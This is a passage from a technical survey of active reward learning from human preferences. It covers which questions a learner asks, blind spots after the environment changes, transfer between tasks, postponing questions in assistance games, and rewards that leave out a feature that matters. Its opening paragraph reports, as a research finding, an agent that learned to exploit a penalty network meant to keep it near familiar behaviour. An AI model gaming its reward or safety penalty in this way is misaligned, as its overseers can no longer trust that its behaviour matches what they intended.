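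They also tried to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. A separate network learned to recognise behaviour unlike that in the comparisons, and the agent was penalised when the network detected such behaviour. The agent learned to exploit the penalty as well, and its performance got worse. A cautious agent may have the same problem if its measure of uncertainty is a fixed network that it can learn to exploit.

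In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), researchers train a simulated robot on comparisons from a person who wants it to handle the larger of two cubes. They then swap the cubes' colours, and a reward model that had relied on colour picks the wrong cube. Collecting people's reasons along with their choices made the learned rewards more accurate after the swap.

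As long as colour and size always go together, a reward for size and a reward for colour lead to the same behaviour. They lie in the same decision region, so a learner that asks only decision-relevant questions would have no reason to distinguish them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses a similar example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin, and the difference has no effect until someone moves the coin.

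### Training a new agent on an old reward

Sometimes the environment stays the same and only the agent is new. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by training a reward and a policy together, then freezing the reward and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 comparisons of short clips. They kept the number of questions fixed and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, from one million to eight million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. With more training, the original agent performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

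McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent that trains for longer soon runs well, so nearly all the clips show good running and few show how a robot gets from bad movement to good. A new agent starts with bad movement, where the reward model has little data. Hu and colleagues point out that a robot which can already stand learns little from a judgement between two ways of falling over. That is true for that robot, but a new one that still has to learn to stand will need the judgement.

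The effect didn't appear on a 10-by-10 grid, where new agents did no worse even though longer training moved the learned reward further from the true one. The experiment also used random pairs for its comparisons, so it doesn't test whether choosing questions for their relevance makes the failure worse. That seems likely, because methods like QPA deliberately concentrate questions on what the agent currently does, whereas in this experiment the concentration was a by-product.

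Another experiment gives some indirect evidence about keeping more than one estimate. The agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms, so the data contain little about the other. When a single network represented the reward, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The network sometimes gave a falsely high reward to places in the unfamiliar room, and the new agents went there. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original.

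This is weaker support for keeping a posterior than it seems. The five networks' false rewards were in different places, so averaging made them smaller. But the agents received only the average and never used the disagreement between the networks to ask a question or avoid the unfamiliar room.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward works only for the agent that trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward function. By this standard, the answers the food robot received about the apple and the corn gave it a good policy for one map but only half of a reward function.

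### Which studies tested decision-relevant questions

| Study | How the learner got its data | What changed before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues, main experiment | Every pair from a fixed set of attempts | The behaviour, as a new agent optimised the reward |
| *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* | Pairs of attempts with the two cubes | The cubes' colours |
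| McKinney and colleagues | Random pairs of clips | The agent |
| *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Demonstrations in one or several environments | The effects of actions |
| Lindner and colleagues | Questions relevant to the decision | Nothing |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Demonstrations relevant to the decision | Nothing |

Lindner and colleagues and Bajgar and colleagues tested decision-relevant questions, but they evaluated each policy in the environment where it had learned. The studies that did change the environment tested learned rewards in general, not decision-relevant questions specifically. Wilde and colleagues came closest to doing both when they checked how well errors in a training situation predicted errors in new ones. In their driving tasks, a good path in training tended to mean good paths in new situations. This did not hold on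 the site with marked areas, which resembles the food world more than the driving tasks do.

The claim that asking only decision-relevant questions causes blind spots therefore rests mostly on the mechanism, which is hard to dispute, and on indirect evidence. How often these blind spots do serious harm is unknown.

### Learners that seek the whole reward also leave gaps

Defenders of decision-relevant questions can reply that every learner has a limited number of questions. The learner that asked about the cherry and the pear also had gaps, and its gaps concerned the only two foods that mattered on the original map. The table below gives each learner's expected regret before it hears any answers, averaged over everything the robot initially considered possible.

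| Foods asked about | Expected regret on the original map | Expected regret on the new map |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and corn | 0 | 0.99 |
| Cherry and pear | 1.13 | 0.19 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

With two questions, asking about the apple and the corn is better on average unless the robot spends more than about 59% of its runs on the new map. The true values in the earlier example made this choice look worse than it usually is.

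Experiments also support the reply. Ellis and colleagues learned a reward with 15 weights in one simulated domain and used it in another, where ten of the features had a different distribution. Maximising information about all the weights did clearly worse than methods that took the second domain into account. The information criterion treats every weight as equally important, so it can select questions about weights that hardly matter in either domain.

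A learner that seeks the whole reward is also limited to the questions it can ask. The food robot can request a rating of any food on the map. If it could only compare routes, neither learner could find out anything about the pear, because no route on the original map includes it.

Both the savings in questions and the extra gaps depend on how much of the environment affects the decision. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the two goals diverged with two starting squares but not when the agent could start anywhere, so a learner aiming to reduce regret left few extra gaps in the second case. Their unweighted score covers every state, which also gives some protection against a new starting square. The version weighted by visits can leave out squares that the current policy never visits.

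The reply is weaker when the learner can ask more questions than it needs. After two questions, the learner that tries to learn the whole reward is still unsure about the apple and the corn, each with a standard deviation of 2. The learner that tries to learn only the best route is still unsure about the cherry and the pear, with standard deviations of 5 and 4, because it had no reason to start with the largest uncertainties. If both get two more questions, the first can ask about the apple and the corn and then know the whole reward. The second stops asking because every remaining question scores zero, so it remains unsure about the cherry and the pear.

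## Choosing questions for future environments, or postponing them

The food robot stopped asking because it scored questions only on its current map. A designer can have it score questions on the maps it may use later, or have it keep its posterior and ask when a new map means the answer could change its decision.

On the new map, where the robot chooses between the corn and the pear, an exact answer about the pear is worth about 1.15 per run. If one run in ten will be on that map, the robot can use the answer in about ten of the next 100 runs, for a total value of about 11.5. So a question with no value for the present choice can easily be worth a few seconds of a person's time.

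### Making plausible rewards agree where they will be used

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure $f$ of how similar two reward functions are, and compute it on situations from the place of use. Ideally, the learner would ask whichever question makes its estimate most similar to the true reward. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it compares pairs of samples from its posterior, as if one were the truth and the other the estimate. It asks the question expected to make the samples agree most:

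$$q^*=\arg\max_q\;\mathbb E_y\Big[\mathbb E_{w,w'\sim P(w\mid\mathcal D,q,y)}\big[f(r_w,r_{w'})\big]\Big]$$

Computed this way, the score would require new samples for every possible answer to every question. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form that uses only samples from the current posterior:

$$q^*=\arg\max_q\;\sum_y\frac{\mathbb E_{w,w'}\big[P(y\mid q,w)\,P(y\mid q,w')\,f(r_w,r_{w'})\big]}{\mathbb E_{w}\big[P(y\mid q,w)\big]}$$

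The learner can calculate $f$ once for each pair of samples and reuse it for every question.

The edge-cutting example has eight equally likely rewards, which differ in whether the person prefers the apple to the corn, likes cherries, and likes pears. Let $f$ be 1 if two rewards recommend the same route and 0 otherwise. On the original map, two randomly sampled rewards agree half the time. Asking the apple-or-corn question raises this to 1, and the other two questions don't change it. Suppose $f$ is instead averaged over that map and another where the best route depends only on whether the person likes pears. Then the apple-or-corn question and the pear question each raise expected agreement to 0.75, and asking both raises it to 1. The cherry question still doesn't help.

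Ellis and colleagues tested three other measures, none of which requires planning a policy for each sample, as IDRL and maximum regret do.

| Measure | How it compares two rewards |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | For each comparison in a test set, it takes the option that one reward favours and the log of the probability that the other reward gives it. It adds these up in both directions. |
| EPIC distance | It measures the distance described earlier, which ignores scaling and shaping. |
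| ρ-projection | It turns each reward into probabilities of choosing each trajectory on a list, using the Boltzmann model, and measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. |

The test comparisons and the listed trajectories should come from the environment where the reward will be used. The measures differ in which rewards they count as equivalent. If one reward assigns two trajectories values of 2 and 0 and another assigns them 4 and 0, the EPIC distance between the rewards is zero. The ρ-projection distinguishes the two rewards, because it gives the better trajectory a probability of 0.88 under the first and 0.98 under the second.

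Information gain about the weights is a special case of the formula. The one-question-ahead method achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement if the objective has the diminishing returns described earlier, but Ellis and colleagues don't show that any of their three measures has this property.

### Three tests of transfer

In all three experiments, a program supplied the answers, which matched the true reward about 95% of the time. In the synthetic test with 15 weights, the features were normally distributed around 0, but in the new domain ten of them were always close to −1 or +1. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection did better than information gain over 50 random sets of true weights. Each measure did best when Ellis and colleagues graded the rewards by that same measure.

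This shift is mild. The ten features keep the same average and almost the same variance, so no feature that hardly mattered before becomes important, and the test has no equivalent of the pear. The result still shows that it helps to account for the place of use.

The second experiment simulated a robot that feeds a patient. The learner asked about movements of a Sawyer arm but needed a reward for a Jaco arm. The reward was minus the distance between the end of the arm and a goal, and only the goal's position was unknown. All three measures led to better rewards for the Jaco than information gain did.

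In the third, the learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum for questions to vets, then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. This could be useful when people find it easier to judge writing on one topic than another. The comments were real, but the preferences were random weights on features such as irony, readability and relevance to the post. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection again beat information gain, and log-likelihood eventually beat ρ-projection even on ρ-projection's own measure. Ellis and colleagues suggest that looking only one question ahead may be the reason.

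The experiments graded the learned rewards by the measures that the questions were chosen to improve. The reported results don't include the regret of policies planned from those rewards, so they don't show how much the behaviour would improve.

### Comparing options that nobody would choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from a designer who writes a reward by trial and error. In its example, Alice wants an agent to buy her flights. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the right flight from a training list, a non-stop daytime flight for \$7. Because the agent didn't pick an overnight flight, she never notices that she forgot to penalise them. If the agent is then offered a \$6 overnight flight and an \$8 daytime flight that are otherwise the same, it will pick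 the overnight one, which is \$1 worse for Alice.

The method asks Alice to choose between reward functions. One query offers two rewards that both ignore stopovers. The first would make the agent buy a \$6 overnight flight, and the second an \$8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the \$7 flight than either of these, but her choice of the second reward shows that she dislikes overnight flights. There would be no reason to ask this query if the learner only had to do well on the training list.

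The learner models Alice as tending to choose the reward whose resulting behaviour she likes best, and it selects queries by information gain about her true reward. Picking only her favourite of ten candidate rewards would have ten possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs could reveal her complete ranking, one of about 3.6 million.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. The learner asked its queries in one training environment and then planned in 100 unseen ones, with different flights or with the objects in new places. After as few as five queries, asking the designer to choose from small sets of options led to lower regret in the unseen environments than asking for one choice from all the candidate rewards, even when the queries were chosen at random. Choosing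 the queries by information gain reduced regret considerably further. The designer in these tests was simulated. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, so Mindermann and colleagues propose designing environments that include the missing features.

### Choosing the environment as well as the behaviour

On the original map, a food robot that can only compare routes can't learn about the pear, but it could ask about routes on an imagined map with the wall removed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) uses this idea in a method called CRED, which chooses each question as follows.

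1. It samples reward weights from the posterior and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. It proposes an environment and plans the best trajectory there under each set of weights.
3. It finds the pair of trajectories whose comparison would give the most information about the weights.
4. It proposes more environments, guided by the scores so far, and asks the best question it has found.

In one test, the learner had to find out how simulated users felt about crossing brick, gravel, sand and grass. It trained on one map and planned on three others. CRED's policies lost 0.7% of the achievable reward on average, compared with 4.4% for the best alternative, although results varied widely. Policies learned with CRED's way of choosing trajectories but a fixed environment lost 4.5%. Designed environments didn't help every learner. On a street map, a learner that showed slightly random versions of its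 current best policy lost 0.6% without them and 3.5% with them.

*CRED*, the 2026 paper on the method, adds a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. The table gives medians, and its first two rows show the correlation between the learned reward and the true one.

| | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | Current best policy in a fixed environment |
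|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The differences in CRED's favour were statistically significant, except for the one between 0.97 and 0.75. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, to be able to check the learned rewards. The study therefore shows that people can answer these questions, but not how well the method learns people's own preferences.

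CRED still tries to learn every weight, so it can ask questions about environments the robot will never encounter. Replacing its information gain with Ellis and colleagues' score would avoid this, and *CRED* describes its framework as open to other objectives. The search also takes a lot of computation. With ten sets of weights and 20 proposed environments, one question requires 200 rounds of planning.

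### How many distinctions matter

As the set of possible environments grows, the learner can safely skip fewer distinctions. The shortcut in the third row, which collects the apple and the corn but misses the cherry, is the one from the earlier example.

| Maps the food robot may face | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| The original map | Whether the apple is worth more than the corn |
| Also the map with the corn and the pear | Also whether the pear is worth more than the corn |
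| Also the map with the shortcut | Also which of the apple, the corn and the cherry is worth least |
| Every possible map, with any added task reward | The value of every state, apart from a constant added to all of them |

The last row is a theorem by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent that performs many tasks for one person. Each task has a known reward, such as a bonus for parking a car, and the person has a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks, such as the value of courtesy to other drivers. They prove that two hidden rewards lead to the same best policies in every task only if they differ by a constant. The scale now matters because the agent must weigh the hidden reward against the known one. Shaping is ruled out because each reward in their model depends on a single state.

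An agent that can choose its own tasks can learn the hidden reward quickly. It can set up an environment where the person either stays in a state forever or leaves for a reference state worth 0. If the person stays, the hidden reward plus the task reward must be at least 0. The agent then changes the task reward to halve the range of possible values again. Seven demonstrations are enough to find a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, for any number of states. The count is this low only because each demonstration covers all the states at once. On a grid of 100 squares, one demonstration contains 99 separate choices.

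In this environment, the agent only has to change the task reward, because the person's choices affect how often they visit each state. That isn't enough in an environment where every policy visits the cherry equally often, because under any task reward, the person's behaviour there can't show what the cherry is worth.

If the future could include any environment, a learner that asks only relevant questions must learn nearly the whole identifiable reward. It saves questions only to the extent that the designer can rule out environments. A designer who wrongly rules one out creates the same kind of blind spot as before.

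### Learning from surprises

Amin and colleagues also consider an agent that can't choose its tasks and doesn't prepare for future ones. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person shows the right one only if the proposal loses more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each correction rules out about half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a new one around the rest. With $d$ unknown weights, the number of mistakes is at most

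$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

For four weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 175. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d\ln(1/\epsilon)$. If the tasks repeat, the agent soon stops making mistakes without ever learning the whole reward. But it learns about the pear only after it proposes a bad route, and someone has to check every proposal.

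### Asking when the choice arises

An agent could instead ask just before it makes such a choice. In most methods described so far, the agent stops asking questions before it uses its final policy. In assistance, it uses one policy both to act and to ask questions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a NeurIPS presentation, contrasts the two approaches. *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a talk for a machine learning reading group in Cambridge, explains that in assistance the agent treats the person as part of the environment and the true reward as a hidden variable it can make inferences about.

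Boutilier's POMDP for planning an interview ends when the program makes its decision. Assistance extends the same idea, because the agent can act, see what happens and ask again. Let $s$ be the state, $P$ the posterior and $c(q)$ the cost of a question, and suppose that the agent collects each reward on arrival. Ignoring what it could learn by watching the person, the value of its situation is

$$V(s,P)=\max\Big\{\max_a\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\mathbb E_P[r(s')]+\gamma V(s',P)\big],\;\max_q\big(-c(q)+\mathbb E_y[V(s,P_y)]\big)\Big\}$$

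A question can therefore wait as long as the agent's next actions would be the same whatever the answer.

Suppose the food robot is on its original map and may later have to make one run on the map with the corn and the pear. Each question carries a penalty of 0.3, and the answer about the pear is worth 1.15 if that run happens. The table shows the average gain compared with never asking.

| Chance of the run on the new map | Ask now | Wait, person always reachable | Wait, person reachable half the time |
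|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

If the person is always reachable, waiting to ask is better whenever the chance of the new map is below 100%, because the robot never asks a question it doesn't need. If the person is reachable only half the time, asking now is better once that chance exceeds about 41%.

Asking later may also produce a more accurate answer, because people's preferences change. An answer about pears from last year may be out of date by the time the robot reaches a pear. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Its model allows the person's preferences to differ from one round to the next.

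The robot can also learn without asking while it waits. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* shows how a robot can infer preferences from how people have left their surroundings. An intact vase in a busy hallway, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk around it. This method works especially well for learning what should be left as it is, which people often forget to mention. A robot that relied on this evidence alone would be reluctant to change anything, so Shah suggests using it to form a prior that later interaction can update.

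### When waiting doesn't work

Planning is harder when the agent can postpone questions than when it asks a fixed set, because it has to consider every future situation together with every belief it might hold by then. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), the few earlier studies of small assistance games used small grids and around ten or fewer possible reward parameters. *AssistanceZero* works with about $10^{400}$, so the number of possible rewards is less of a barrier than it was.

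The agent also needs a good model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals depends on what else the person might have done. Walking past a pear is evidence of dislike only if the owner would have taken a pear they liked. A robot that assumes this would misread an owner who left the pear for it to collect.

Some choices come too quickly for a person to be asked about them. A car at 100 km/h travels 83 to 139 metres in the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed to compare two clips, so its designers have to settle preferences about such choices in advance or choose a safe default. Large language models have a similar constraint during training because it mostly runs without a person present. They can postpone questions more easily when someone is using them.

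Irreversible actions create a different timing problem. If the route to the pear passes through a gate that locks behind the robot, the robot has to ask before it goes through. A policy that plans ahead will do so if its model of the world includes the lock, but one that looks only at the next step will ask when it reaches the pear, after the alternative is no longer available.

Asking early requires a forecast of where the robot will work, while waiting requires a posterior that is wide where the robot knows little and a person who can answer in time. A designer can combine the two by having the robot ask in advance about choices that it must make quickly, can't undo or is likely to face when nobody is around, and postpone the rest. This division seems sensible, but the experiments above don't test it, because none of them compares early and late questions on the same tasks. It also wouldn't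 have helped the household robot deal with the cat, because the cat wasn't on the robot's list of features.

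## When the space of possible rewards omits what matters

The food robot never asked about the pear on its first map, but it had an uncertain belief about the pear, so it could calculate when a question became worthwhile. The household robot has no belief about the cat because its hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can represent, contains none that depends on where the cat is. A question about the cat is therefore worth nothing to it on this map or any later one, so postponing the question doesn't help.

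This problem is called misspecification. A learner is misspecified if the true reward, or the way people answer, lies outside its model.

### Questions that always score zero

Suppose a robot carries things through a house, and its reward function is a weighted sum of speed and smoothness. The user also cares how close the robot comes to a vase. Two paths are equally fast and smooth, but one passes 5 cm from the vase and the other stays a metre away. The two paths have the same reward whatever the weights, so the Bradley-Terry model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen.

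Knowing the weights wouldn't help the learner predict the answer, so the information gain of this comparison is zero. The other scores are zero too. The paths' returns are equal under every hypothesis, so there is no difference in return for IDRL to estimate, and choosing either path over the other causes no regret. No answer eliminates a hypothesis, so edge cutting removes no edges. Merker and colleagues note that their own method has the same limit, since a comparison gives no information if the two trajectories agree on all the features that count.

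Volume removal is an exception, because it favours questions with unpredictable answers and this answer is as unpredictable as possible. But asking the question wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule would multiply the probability of every hypothesis by the same 0.5, which leaves the posterior unchanged.

### Mistaking the vase for speed

The vase also affects the user's answers to other questions, and the learner has to explain those answers with the features it has. Suppose two routes through the house are equally smooth, but the fast one scores 1 for speed and the slow one scores 0. The user values speed at 1 but loses 3 if the robot passes close to the vase, which stands on the fast route. The fast route is then worth −2 to the user and the slow one 0, so with $\beta=1$ the user picks the slow route 88% of the time.

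The robot can only conclude that the user dislikes speed. If it starts with two equally likely speed weights, +1 and −1, each answer in favour of the slow route multiplies the odds of −1 by about 2.7. After nine such answers and one in favour of the fast route, the odds are nearly 3,000 to 1. The robot will then move slowly even in rooms without a vase. If it has to choose between a slow route past the vase and a fast route that avoids the vase, it will take the slow one.

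If the robot can choose any speed weight, it will settle on about −2 after many answers. The table compares this learned reward with the user's real answers.

| Comparison | What the user tends to pick | How often | How often the robot expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route past the vase, or slow route away from it | Slow | 88% | 88% |
| Fast or slow route, both away from the vase | Fast | 73% | 12% |
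| Equally fast routes, one past the vase | The one away from it | 95% | 50% |

A learner that asks only about its leading policies may never ask for any comparison except the one in the first row. In this house, those policies are the fast route past the vase and the slow route that avoids it. The learned weight predicts the answers to that comparison perfectly, so the robot has a narrow posterior and accurate predictions even though its reward is wrong. The comparison in the second row would expose the error, but it involves the same difference in speed and smoothness as the first, so the robot has no reason to prefer it.

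A more varied set of questions wouldn't teach the robot about the vase, but it would make the problem visible, because the user would seem to answer almost at random. If the questions were split evenly between the two kinds, the user would pick the slow route 57% of the time, and the best-fitting speed weight would be about −0.3.

### When chosen data do worse than random data

Statisticians studied this problem before it came up in reward learning. A learner that chooses its own data usually trains on different cases from those where it will use the model, a mismatch called covariate shift. Sugiyama (2006) explains that this mismatch biases ordinary least squares only if the model is wrong, and that collecting more data then doesn't remove the bias.

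*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows why with a simple example. A learner fits a straight line, $y=\beta x$, to data from the curve $y=x^2$. If it samples evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is 0.75, so it predicts 0.75 at $x=1$, where the true value is 1. If it samples only between 0 and 0.2, the best slope is 0.15, so it predicts only 0.15 at the same point. A learner that fits $y=\beta x^2$ gets the right curve from either sample, because its model extends correctly to places it didn't sample.

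Sloman and colleagues then tested simulated preference learning. The questions offered 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the person could take the gamble or keep what they had. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. When the simulated people did follow it, choosing questions by information gain led to accurate predictions sooner than choosing them at random. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing questions by information gain led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random, even after 100 questions.

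The damage tended to grow with the size of the model's error. In the regression experiments, it disappeared when the learner assumed ten times as much noise in the data, and assuming noisier choices also helped in the preference experiment. But a learner that assumes more noise draws weaker conclusions from each answer, which is a poor tradeoff if the model was nearly right. *Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) shows that the usual way of choosing data is still justified when the model is only slightly wrong.

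These experiments measured predictions over all the gambles and used information gain about the parameters, so they don't directly test decision-relevant questions. Such questions cover an even narrower range of cases, which would worsen the bias in predictions about other cases. The effect on the decision itself depends on whether the omitted feature matters to that decision.

In the regression experiments, the learner chose data without using the results it had already seen, so it would sample the same points however badly the model fitted them. The Gaussian form of IDRL has the same weakness as long as its candidate policies stay the same, because an answer changes the variance by the same amount whatever the answer is.

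One remedy is to give more weight to cases that the learner sampled too rarely. If a kind of comparison makes up half of future use but only 5% of the questions, each answer to it gets a weight of ten. Bach, in *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, shows that such weights can remove the lasting bias, but they can also make the estimate very sensitive to a few answers. Every kind of case must also have some chance of being selected, since no weight can make up for a question the learner never asks. Even with these weights, the learner ends up with only the best reward function in its hypothesis space, which in the vase example might still be a wrong speed weight, such as −0.3.

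Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the part of the error that questions can reduce from the part they can't. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best function the model can represent, and $\hat f$ the function it has learned. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb E\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big]$$

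The first term comes from the limits of the model, and no amount of data changes it. The second comes from having too little data or the wrong data. The third can add to the error or cancel part of it. For example, if the best function is 3 too high at some point, the squared error there is 16 when the learned function is 1 higher than the best and 4 when it is 1 lower.

Tang and colleagues therefore multiply information gain by two other factors. One favours questions that make the data resemble future use, and the other favours questions where the two kinds of error are likely to cancel. In three simulated tasks with wrong models, including locating sound sources and timing blood samples, this score led to better predictions than information gain alone or random sampling. It can limit the damage from an omitted feature, but it can't lead the learner to ask about that feature. A comparison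 of two paths that differ only in their distance from the vase still scores zero, because its information gain is zero.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person does. Most learners fix the Boltzmann model's reliability coefficient $\beta$, but this robot estimates $\beta$ together with the reward weights. If the person's behaviour looks almost random under every possible set of weights, the robot concludes that its hypothesis space is probably missing something. It can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input instead of learning the wrong reward from it.

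They tested this on a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people physically guided the arm to show it what to do. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a distance that wasn't one of the robot's features, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

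But from a different starting position, some people's movements kept the cup away from both their body and the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The vase example had the same problem, because speed and closeness to the vase always went together. The robot can also have low confidence when it does have the right feature. To keep the cup as close to the table as possible, a person would have to lower it immediately and slide it along, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked unreliable.

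A second version of the method learns from physical corrections while the robot moves. It compares the person's push with the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If someone pushes hard to turn a cup upright and the cup's height barely changes, the push was probably not meant to correct its height. A robot with a fixed $\beta$ still changed how much weight it gave to distance from the table, and its movements began to oscillate. In a study with 12 new participants, estimating $\beta$ significantly reduced regret when people corrected something the robot had no feature for, and did as well as a fixed $\beta$ when the robot had the feature.

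Bobu and colleagues expect detection to get harder as hypothesis spaces grow, because a richer space is more likely to contain some explanation for any single input. Only varied input can then show that no single hypothesis explains it all. Their experiments didn't include preference questions, but their reasoning suggests that a learner that asks very similar questions may not discover that its hypothesis space is missing something. In the vase example, a robot that asked only the first kind of question would estimate a high $\beta$ and have no reason to doubt its model.

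### Asking for the reason

A robot can also ask why the person prefers one option. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a simulated car asks which of two trajectories the user prefers and which feature most influenced that preference. The learner uses the second answer as evidence about the feature weights, because people should tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward.

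The car had seven features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars. Ten people answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with the additional question, then compared how the resulting cars drove in ten new situations. They chose the car trained with the additional question 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons more reliably when they were also asked for a reason. This may be partly because the method selected trajectories that differed in only a few features.

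But the answer must be one of the car's seven features. If the user's reason isn't on the list, they have to name something else or say they don't know. In the vase example, a user who named speed as the closest available answer would strengthen the robot's mistake. Answering "none of these" would be direct evidence of a missing feature, but the experiments didn't offer that option. The learner skipped the update after "I don't know", and the model meant to predict this answer treated it as a sign that features mattered about equally.

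### Features that are unresolved and features that are absent

Merker and colleagues' method deals with features on the robot's list that its teacher neglected. For example, a person demonstrating how to carry a mug may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. The method sorts the features into three groups and adjusts the prior for each.

| Feature | Prior on its weight | Effect on questions |
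|---|---|---|
| Well taught | What the demonstrations showed | Few questions |
| Neglected by the teacher | Flat, so every weight is about equally plausible | Most questions |
| Irrelevant to the task | Concentrated near zero | Almost no questions |

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain and tells the person which neglected features to focus on. In simulation, the adjusted prior led to 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and people found questions with explanations easier to answer.

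The robot can give a wide prior to the weight of a neglected feature, but an absent feature has no weight, so no choice of prior can direct questions towards it. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. In one of their demonstrations, an arm carries a knife through a kitchen, and the robot can ask about a cat only because someone put the arm's distance from the cat on the list.

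A robot may also learn almost nothing about a feature that is on its list. Merker and colleagues use a language model to identify irrelevant features. If the model wrongly classified distance from the vase as irrelevant, the prior might give that feature's weight a standard deviation of 0.01. Comparing two paths that differed only in this feature, by 1, would then provide about 0.00002 bits of information. The robot would therefore almost never ask about the vase, although it could learn about it in principle.

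The explanations could also hide a missing feature. If the robot asks the user to consider only speed, and the user manages to ignore the vase, the answers will no longer misrepresent how much the user values speed, but they also won't show that anything else matters. One participant in the study wasn't sure how much weight to give the named feature compared with everything else.

The robot has to acquire a missing feature before it can ask about it. Merker and colleagues note that features can come from a designer, from learning, or from a language model given a description of the task. Once the robot can measure its distance from the vase, it can give that feature's weight a wide prior, and the usual acquisition functions will work. It also has to reconsider the answers it has already received, because those about the fast route now have two possible explanations.

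A neural network that works from camera images may be able to represent closeness to the vase from the start. But if every fast route in its training data passes the vase, people's answers don't determine whether they dislike speed or closeness to the vase. Being able to represent closeness then helps only if a later question separates it from speed. Bobu and colleagues add that even complex models may not cover everything people care about, and that continually extending a model to fit new input can make it overfit the latest examples.

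### Questions the model wouldn't choose

A learner can reserve some questions for comparisons its acquisition function wouldn't select. Sloman and colleagues recommend more exploratory trials of this kind but didn't test them.

Such questions could help in the vase example. Suppose the robot asks five random questions about fast and slow routes that avoid the vase, and the user picks the fast one four times. Under the learned speed weight of −2, the chance of at least four such answers is less than one in a thousand. The robot has to use this result to test its model. If it only adds the answers to its posterior, the speed weight will move towards zero and the vase will still be missing from the model.

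Finding such comparisons by chance may take many questions. If one question in ten is random, and one random question in ten is such a comparison, the robot needs about 500 questions to get five of them. The reserved questions also leave less time for others. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, agents did worse when 20% of their questions came from old behaviour, although those tasks left out no relevant feature. A designer can reduce the number of reserved questions needed by deliberately varying the situations, for example by moving furniture in a simulator so that fast routes don't always pass the same objects.

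The comparison that the robot scores at zero may be the best test of whether its hypotheses omit something. Suppose ten people compare the same two paths, which are equally fast and smooth, and all ten pick the one away from the vase. Under every hypothesis, each answer is a coin toss, so the chance of ten identical answers is 1 in 512. This result would show that something was missing, but not what it was. Ten answers from one person would be less convincing because they wouldn't be independent.

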